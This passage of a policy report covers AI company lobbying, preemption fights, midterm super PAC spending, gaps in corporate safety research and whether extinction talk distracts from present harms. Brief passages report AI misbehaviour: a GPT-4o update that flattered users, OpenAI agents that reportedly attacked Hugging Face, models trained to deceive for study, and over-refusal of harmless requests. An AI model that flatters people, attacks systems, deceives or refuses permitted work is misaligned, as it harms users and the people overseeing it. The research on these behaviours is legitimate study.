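OpenAI's position changed more than its rivals' did. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed regulatory relief for AI companies in return for working with the federal government. By mid-2026 it was promoting what it called "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and Congress builds on them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes nearly identical definitions and enforcement rules in California, New York and Illinois. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists had encouraged Illinois legislators to aim for a "de facto" national standard. OpenAI's support for SB 315 therefore looks partly like a way to get a single national rule while Congress was deadlocked.

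The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and a former Google employee, proposed a bill to make AI companies explain how they would protect consumers. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), he said the bill never reached a vote after the administration sent a one-line memo calling it "unfixable".

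In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but would still let them regulate how people use it. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Although both proposals are called "preemption," the ten-year freeze would have left many risks without any rule, while this draft would replace state rules with federal duties that are stricter in some ways.

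The large AI companies support a single rule over varied state laws. Because the state safety laws largely exempt small developers, the work of complying with different laws falls mainly on the large companies. They would be expected to want a single rule to save money, whatever they think about competition. If start-ups were not exempt, this position would be harder to reconcile with the capture theory, because fifty sets of paperwork would burden start-ups most, and a company that wanted barriers to competition should welcome that.

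### What the companies spend on lobbying

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. The three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to different accounting methods, which also make Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the other two.

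PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Over nine months, then, Anthropic spent $5.64 million and OpenAI $3.75 million. Anthropic's spending has grown from the "at least $50,000" that Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported for one quarter of 2023, when the company had just registered to lobby. Its nine-month total is still only about 0.02% of its revenue over the same period.

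Older technology companies usually spend more. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Much of that money goes to lobbying on subjects such as privacy and children's online safety, so these totals overstate their spending on AI. But Microsoft, Meta and Google also spent the most on AI lobbying in 2025, when Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

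The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not its position. Anthropic and Nvidia both list export controls, for example, but Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia wants to sell more chips there. OpenAI's list includes copyright, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks the industry's lobbying has been as much about "deterring regulation" as about winning government support for its growth.

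### Rival committees in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their backers spent far more on elections than the developers spent on lobbying. Much of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money directly to candidates.

Leading the Future, a network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules and opposes strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Public First, led by former congressmen from both parties, supports candidates who favour stricter regulation. Some of its money came from Amodei and from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action.

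*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, from NDTV Profit, reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two of the races still uncalled. Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, as saying in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. That was wrong about these two networks, but closer to true of technology billionaires' total giving. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, though not all of it was about AI.

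Leading the Future's better win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network spent more than $4 million defending Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. He won, but came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

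Leading the Future had its biggest success in June, when Bores lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It had spent $8 million against him, and Public First had spent $15 million for him. OpenAI's president, Brockman, was funding the campaign against Bores, which is hard to reconcile with the company's stated policy, since OpenAI was by then promoting Bores's RAISE Act as part of the basis for a national standard. Brockman gave the money personally, so we shouldn't treat it as OpenAI's official position. After the primary, many OpenAI employees objected, and he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

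Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law. But the two networks need different numbers of allies in Congress. Senate rules usually require 60 votes to pass a bill, so 41 senators can block one. Leading the Future can therefore get much of what it wants in Washington by blocking bills, but it needs Congress to pass one to override state laws.

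### Which pattern fits best?

The companies have lobbied for different things, broadly in line with their businesses. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have mainly wanted light rules. Meta released open-weight models for years, and a duty to control every copy would have been expensive for it. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that could grow large enough for the laws to cover them. OpenAI has most consistently wanted a single national standard. It accepted stricter state laws once they were similar enough to serve as that standard and several states were going to regulate anyway.

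Anthropic fits the capture theory best, because it spends money to elect people who want stricter rules and supports requirements that it already meets. But it also asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047 and reportedly helped to delay SB 315 by a year. A company using these laws mainly to burden its competitors would have wanted them to start sooner, but so might a company that feared AGI, so these concessions don't show whether Anthropic was sincere. It seems to have been willing to accept less strict rules in exchange for a law that could pass and that it could easily comply with.

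## Which risks do companies study, and which do they neglect?

AI companies publish a lot of research on making models follow instructions and on testing them before release, but little on what happens once people start using them. Commercial incentives explain only part of this pattern, since university researchers, who don't sell chatbots, neglect many of the same subjects. The companies' formal safety frameworks cover even fewer harms, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control.

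### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from OpenAlex, an open research database, and added papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation" to find papers on safety and reliability. A language model then checked the matches and rejected most of them, leaving 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

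The researchers also used a language model to sort each paper into one of eight categories. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Companies wrote little about policy, AI agents or risks that appear after release. But their papers were more influential, averaging 78 citations for each paper on generative AI, compared with 22 for the universities.

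Strauss and colleagues got their best-known result from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, including those that weren't about safety. They looked for eight areas in which AI products could do serious harm or expose their makers to lawsuits. Only 67 company papers, about 4%, dealt with any of them. The universities did little better, with 217 papers, or 6%. These counts divide each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

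| Area | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 14.8 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 14.8 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 10.1 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 7.8 | 24 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 4.2 | 7 | 4.6 |
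| Copyright | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.3 |

If the companies had written about these areas as often as the universities did, they would have produced about 93 papers instead of 67. They fell short mainly on medicine and misinformation, but wrote about accuracy twice as often as the universities, which makes commercial sense because customers don't want a chatbot that makes things up. The universities wrote hardly any more often about persuasion, flattery and addiction, the subjects a company might most want to avoid. None of the papers in this group, from either side, covered addiction itself or the relationships people form with chatbots.

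Keyword searches are crude. A paper counted under finance if its title or abstract contained the word "financial", and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. Many of the others may have been about using AI in banks. The search would also have missed a paper on lonely users that didn't contain words such as "addictive".

The 4% figure is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, and about five in six of those weren't about safety. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, misquotes the figure when it claims that 96% of the companies' "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release.

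### What publication counts miss

A company can study a risk without publishing a paper about it. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which developers report how a new model performed in tests, including some tests of persuasion. They also note that companies revise their models in response to user reports.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched technical reports and system cards that seven developers published between 2022 and 2025. They found that developers had paid attention to discrimination and hate speech from the start, had long considered sexual and violent content, and had paid more attention to weapons and cyberattacks in the last two years. So companies don't ignore present harms in general, but their documents mostly leave out harm from relying on the product too much, such as addiction or the loss of skills that people stop practising.

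University researchers again neglected similar risks. Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 papers on threats to users' thinking or mental health among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. Psychologists and doctors who study these problems usually publish elsewhere, so the count reflects the priorities of computer scientists more than those of researchers as a whole.

Public information isn't enough to determine what share of a company's research effort goes to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from titles which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index concerned safety. The share of titles about safety had clearly fallen at Anthropic, but it had risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind.

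Anthropic's decline may not be real. The analysis missed a separate Anthropic site where many of its alignment researchers publish, and Anthropic's product teams may have started posting more. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. All three companies keep secret most of the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety makes up a larger share of their published work than of their research as a whole.

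### Research that also improves the product

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looks more closely at work on large-scale accidents and misuse. It identifies 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training, 24% about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 13% about robustness to unusual inputs and 11% about tests for dangerous abilities.

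Human feedback was the most popular subject and the most obviously profitable. Developers first used it as a safety technique. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. The same method turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, so even a company that didn't care about safety would pay for it.

Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, or on limiting the damage from a model that its developer can't trust. Two years later, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The companies had neglected some catastrophic risks as well as present harms. This fits the simpler idea that they favour useful research, not the idea that they favour research on catastrophe to distract people.

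But incentives don't fully explain which risks companies study. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies' incentives to grow much for research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can test ways of catching them. Anthropic has since published several such studies, perhaps because its researchers were worried or because such work is good for its reputation.

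When safety research also makes a product better, a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often this could happen. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score. They then checked whether models with high scores also did well on tests that researchers use to measure safety.

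Among 26 chat models, the capability score had a 79% correlation with MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, and a 62% correlation with Chatbot Arena. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two measures of alignment behaved much like further tests of ability. A company could improve its results on both by training a bigger model.

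MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena reward answers that people like, and people like clever answers, so the overlap is unsurprising. A more capable model may also be safer in some ways, because it makes fewer mistakes. Ren and colleagues, many of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, wanted safety researchers to focus on problems that making models bigger won't solve on its own. The Center published the extinction statement, so this criticism of safety research also comes from people who fear AGI.

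Later studies have found that safety isn't a single quality. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines eight safety tests across 134 models and finds that they measure three separate things. One is how readily a model refuses. Models that refuse a lot do well on tests with harmful requests, but badly on a test with harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, also finds no good evidence of one underlying safety factor. Companies can therefore choose tests on which their models score well, and a claim that a new model is "safer" means little unless the company names the test.

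### Findings that could hurt the company

Research on addiction or copyright can expose a company to legal risk instead of improving its product. If a company studies whether its chatbot makes teenagers dependent, a bereaved family's lawyers may later use the findings to show that it knew of the harm. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and to nearly 30 copyright suits against model developers. A company that avoids such research creates less evidence against itself, though ignorance is a poor defence if a court decides that it should have investigated.

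Outsiders can't easily do the research instead. To find out whether people become more dependent over time, a researcher needs months of their conversations, which the companies hold. The companies have good reasons not to give private conversations to strangers, but they also have an interest in withholding evidence of harm. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers limited access to usage data, with personal details protected, and shielding companies that cooperate from some lawsuits.

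Even when a company studies an awkward subject, the results may not affect its products. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and had to withdraw it. Some testers had felt something was off, but trials with users looked good, so the company went ahead. According to the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI later admitted that it was researching emotional reliance but hadn't made that research part of its release process. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this was an honest technical mistake. Strauss and colleagues blame competition for users, which pushes companies to release updates quickly, though both explanations could be right.

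The most direct accusation of suppression concerns OpenAI's economists. Tom Cunningham left the company's economic research team in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on WIRED's reporting. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that the company had allegedly become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. The head of the economic research team reported to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs.

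OpenAI told WIRED that the team does rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. In an internal message reported by WIRED, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects. But because it was putting AI into the world, he wrote, it had to take responsibility for outcomes as well as study them. This isn't quite a denial, since a company that prefers to wait until it has a solution will publish less bad news.

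OpenAI has since published on job losses. Its economists list layoffs among their subjects in OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". The economists estimated that 18% of American jobs were at relatively higher risk in the near term, and that even these were more likely to change or grow than to disappear, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*.

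These publications show that OpenAI lets its economists write about job losses, but they don't show whether the company would have released a gloomier estimate. OpenAI could address that doubt by promising at the start of a study to publish the results, whatever they are, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

Job loss is also a less awkward subject for AI companies than addiction. Anthropic has proposed wage insurance now, and regular payments to everyone and new taxes if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. Warning parents that AI makes teenagers dependent doesn't help companies sell it, but warning that it will replace workers can, because it implies to customers that the product works.

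### The harms that safety frameworks name

The leading companies have written safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta named similar harms. Similar harms also appear in California's SB 53 and in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

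| Document | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control, or AI that automates AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Monitored, without a threshold | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dropped in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Added in 2025 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | If the AI acts without human oversight | Yes | No |
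| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the six puts discrimination, addiction or job loss on its main list. The companies' ordinary usage policies do forbid some harms outside those lists, such as fraud and the sexual abuse of children. But companies use the frameworks to state what might make them delay a model, so leaving a harm out has consequences.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite choices about manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability and said it would address the risk through its usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Both companies sell chatbots to the public, so a shared commercial interest can't explain the difference.

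SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides over several years, those deaths wouldn't count, because they would be separate incidents. Lost wages wouldn't count either, however large the sum.

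The EU's list became shorter during drafting. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, named six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies could consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

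The final version, from July 2025, names four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more freedom to decide which ones to identify. Copyright has its own chapter.

Independent experts wrote the Code, and almost a thousand people and organisations took part in the consultation. But the large model developers also had their own workshops with the experts in charge. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that civil society groups had nothing comparable. This extra access may have helped to remove discrimination from the main list, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Meta refused to sign the Code even with the shorter list.

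### Reasons other than self-interest

People outside AI companies also have reasons to put weapons and loss of control first. An engineered disease could kill millions of people, and nobody could withdraw it the way a developer can withdraw a chatbot that flatters its users, although withdrawing the chatbot comes too late for anyone who has already died. If a company can prevent only some harms, it makes sense to start with those that would be largest and hardest to undo.

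But severity doesn't justify the whole selection. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. Two of the five risks they thought likely to do the most severe harm by 2030 were dangerous capabilities in general and weapons and cyberattacks in particular. The other three were reckless competition between developers, concentrated power and false information. None of the six documents in the table names any of these three as a main risk.

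Some harms are also much easier to test for. A tester can tell from a single answer whether a model has explained how to make a nerve agent. Dependence builds up over many conversations, and the user may have been lonely before the first one. Chalkidis and Søgaard think this difficulty helps explain why researchers neglect dependence, along with the pressure on academics to choose problems that will quickly yield a paper. Companies have less of an excuse than academics, because they can see how their customers' use changes over months.

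A developer may also be the wrong organisation to prevent a harm. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an image model to diagnose skin cancer. If the model works less well on dark skin, the hospital is well placed to notice, because it has the patients and their later test results. A hospital can do little about a model that helps someone build a weapon, so it is reasonable to ask more of the developer in that case.

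Other laws already cover many present harms. Employment discrimination and fraud are illegal whether or not they involve AI. The AI Act also has separate rules for risky uses such as hiring and lending, which is a sensible reason to leave discrimination out of a code for model developers. However, the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 or later, so for now the gap in protection is wider than lawmakers intended. Existing law is also a poor reason to leave out job loss, since few laws make an AI developer responsible for it.

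In their public documents, large companies acknowledge the risk of discrimination by AI far more often than distant catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues read annual reports and other documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the top 100, 41% acknowledged that AI could discriminate, while 4% mentioned dangerous capabilities and 2% mentioned AI that acts against human goals. Only 3% mentioned job loss and inequality, and 32% of the companies acknowledged no AI risk at all.

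The pattern was the same among companies that develop general-purpose AI, such as Google, Meta and Alibaba. Of the 13 in the top 100, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and two acknowledged the risk of misaligned AI. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the sample because neither was listed at the time. Including them would probably have raised the count for misaligned AI.

Saeri and colleagues compared these acknowledgements with the experts' ratings and found no relationship between how severe a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. Companies were somewhat more likely to mention risks their own industry was vulnerable to, but no more likely to mention risks they were responsible for addressing. This looks more like ordinary corporate caution than a plan to frighten the public.

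## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Experiments and polls suggest that talk of extinction hasn't made the public less worried about present harms. It has influenced some governments' priorities, especially Britain's, and brought large donors into research on catastrophic risk. Of the harms critics want governments to tackle first, discrimination has lost the most official attention, but politics explains that loss better than fear of extinction does.

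### The argument and its premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from press articles and interviews with critics, including Timnit Gebru and the editors of the journal Nature. It runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
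2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt every effect in the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Executives have also dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google as evidence that companies do attend to present harms, because its chief executive called its biased and historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also note that Governor Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, the California bill about catastrophic risk.

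Some of these replies are weak. Any company will apologise for an embarrassing public failure, even if it ignores harms that nobody has noticed. The point about Newsom is also out of date, because California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on catastrophic risk, though these needn't have replaced any others. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

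The second premise assumes that attention to one risk takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues think it often doesn't, because people who worry about extinction have to consider many ways in which AI could go wrong. They cite a 2023 analysis that found steady or growing interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches and the funding of ethics organisations. But they accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a developer that spends its time removing biased text from training data may do little to prevent loss of control.

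Critics can make their case without showing all four effects. It would be enough if talk of extinction used up one scarce resource needed to deal with present harms, such as public concern, officials' time or money. Public concern is the least likely to run out, since people can worry about two things at once. Time and money are more limited, because an hour or a dollar spent on extinction risk can't also be spent on present harms.

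### Do people stop worrying about other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They published their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the convenient results.

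Researchers randomly assigned some participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

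The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would seem significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
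|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
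| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, and in the first study they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. The only result suggesting distraction came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the change in concern, which rules out a large fall but not a small one.

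Participants in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they could rate both kinds of harm highly without choosing between them, so we can't infer from these ratings which kind they would want a legislator with time for only one bill to address.

A single exposure also can't reproduce years of agenda-setting, in which editors and officials keep returning to one subject and leave others out. The experiment added five headlines to what people already knew, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about a faulty welfare algorithm. The researchers also surveyed members of the public, not ministers who had spent months preparing for a summit. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction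 in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from autumn 2026, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% of it eliminating many jobs and 54% of it increasing inequality, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of both extinction (40% to 24%) and greater inequality (66% to 36%). If worry about extinction displaced worry about inequality, we might expect the party more worried about extinction to be less worried about inequality. But the poll was taken after years of talk about extinction, so we can't tell from it what people would have thought otherwise.

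In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

### How extinction reached the official agenda

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, thinks AI companies deliberately changed what officials meant by "AI risk". In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which cast doubt on evidence of harm. He says US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed proven risks but never included societal collapse. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the wording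 of the extinction statement in a speech. Moments later, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States.

The emphasis did change, but Kayser-Bril overstates how new the subject was. The White House's best-known AI report of 2016 discussed superintelligent machines that might cause human extinction, and concluded that such concerns should have little influence on current policy. So officials knew the argument before 2023 but took it more seriously later. ChatGPT and the warnings of Hinton and Bengio could explain that change just as well as company lobbying.

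Kayser-Bril infers the companies' motive from what they stood to gain, and cites no document showing such a plan. If the companies hoped that talk of extinction would spare them the EU's AI Act, they failed, because the final law kept its rules on hiring, lending and other risky uses, and added duties for developers of the largest models. When the EU later postponed many of the rules on risky uses, it mainly cited the need for simpler rules and more competitive businesses.

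There is clearer evidence that donors worried about extinction gained access to lawmakers. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, reports that in 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. But only one of the nine forums on AI that the senators held in 2023 was about "doomsday scenarios". Others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright.

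### The Bletchley summit

The strongest case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and experts wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and union federations representing tens of millions of workers among the signatories. The signatories objected to a "closed door event" about remote risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted to discuss workers fired by an algorithm, people unfairly profiled by lenders, and police use of facial recognition and discredited crime predictions.

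The organisers invited some critics. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute attended both days and warned government leaders and company executives about "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). The signatories considered such invitations selective and limited.

Corporate influence plausibly explains part of this. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and announced the summit two weeks later. But he also had political reasons to choose a subject Britain could claim to lead on. He wanted governments to agree on the first international statement about these risks, and boasted that Britain's £100 million taskforce was the world's largest investment in AI safety, according to Computer Weekly. He didn't think people needed to lose sleep over extinction, but he thought the consequences were serious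 enough to justify the focus.

Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by noting that climate summits also focus on global warming rather than on problems such as local air pollution. That is a fair defence of one meeting, but the taskforce grew into a permanent institute, so the government's choice of subject had lasting effects.

### Why Britain's institute dropped bias

On 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also set up a new team on criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change".

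The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day, mainly to use AI in public services. Although the timing looks suspicious, Anthropic had no obvious reason to want less research on bias. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was more worried about the institute's ties to the defence ministry. She feared that superficial testing would clear unsafe models for military use, and wanted the testers kept independent of industry partnerships (Khlaaf, 2025).

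National security explains the new priorities better than corporate influence does. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. But national security doesn't explain why the government announced so publicly that it was giving up work on bias. Days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that he wasn't there to talk about safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", echoing other calls that week for a less cautious approach, according to Fortune (2025). The American administration was hostile to work on both bias and safety, which gave the British government a diplomatic reason to stop using both words.

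The renaming is therefore a poor example of extinction drawing attention away from present harms. Two present harms, fraud and child sexual abuse, gained attention, while bias lost it. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found the change on bias deeply concerning. Kyle's letter assigned bias to other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which had offered about £400,000 when it opened in 2023, less than half a per cent of the taskforce's initial budget.

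### Laws and votes since 2023

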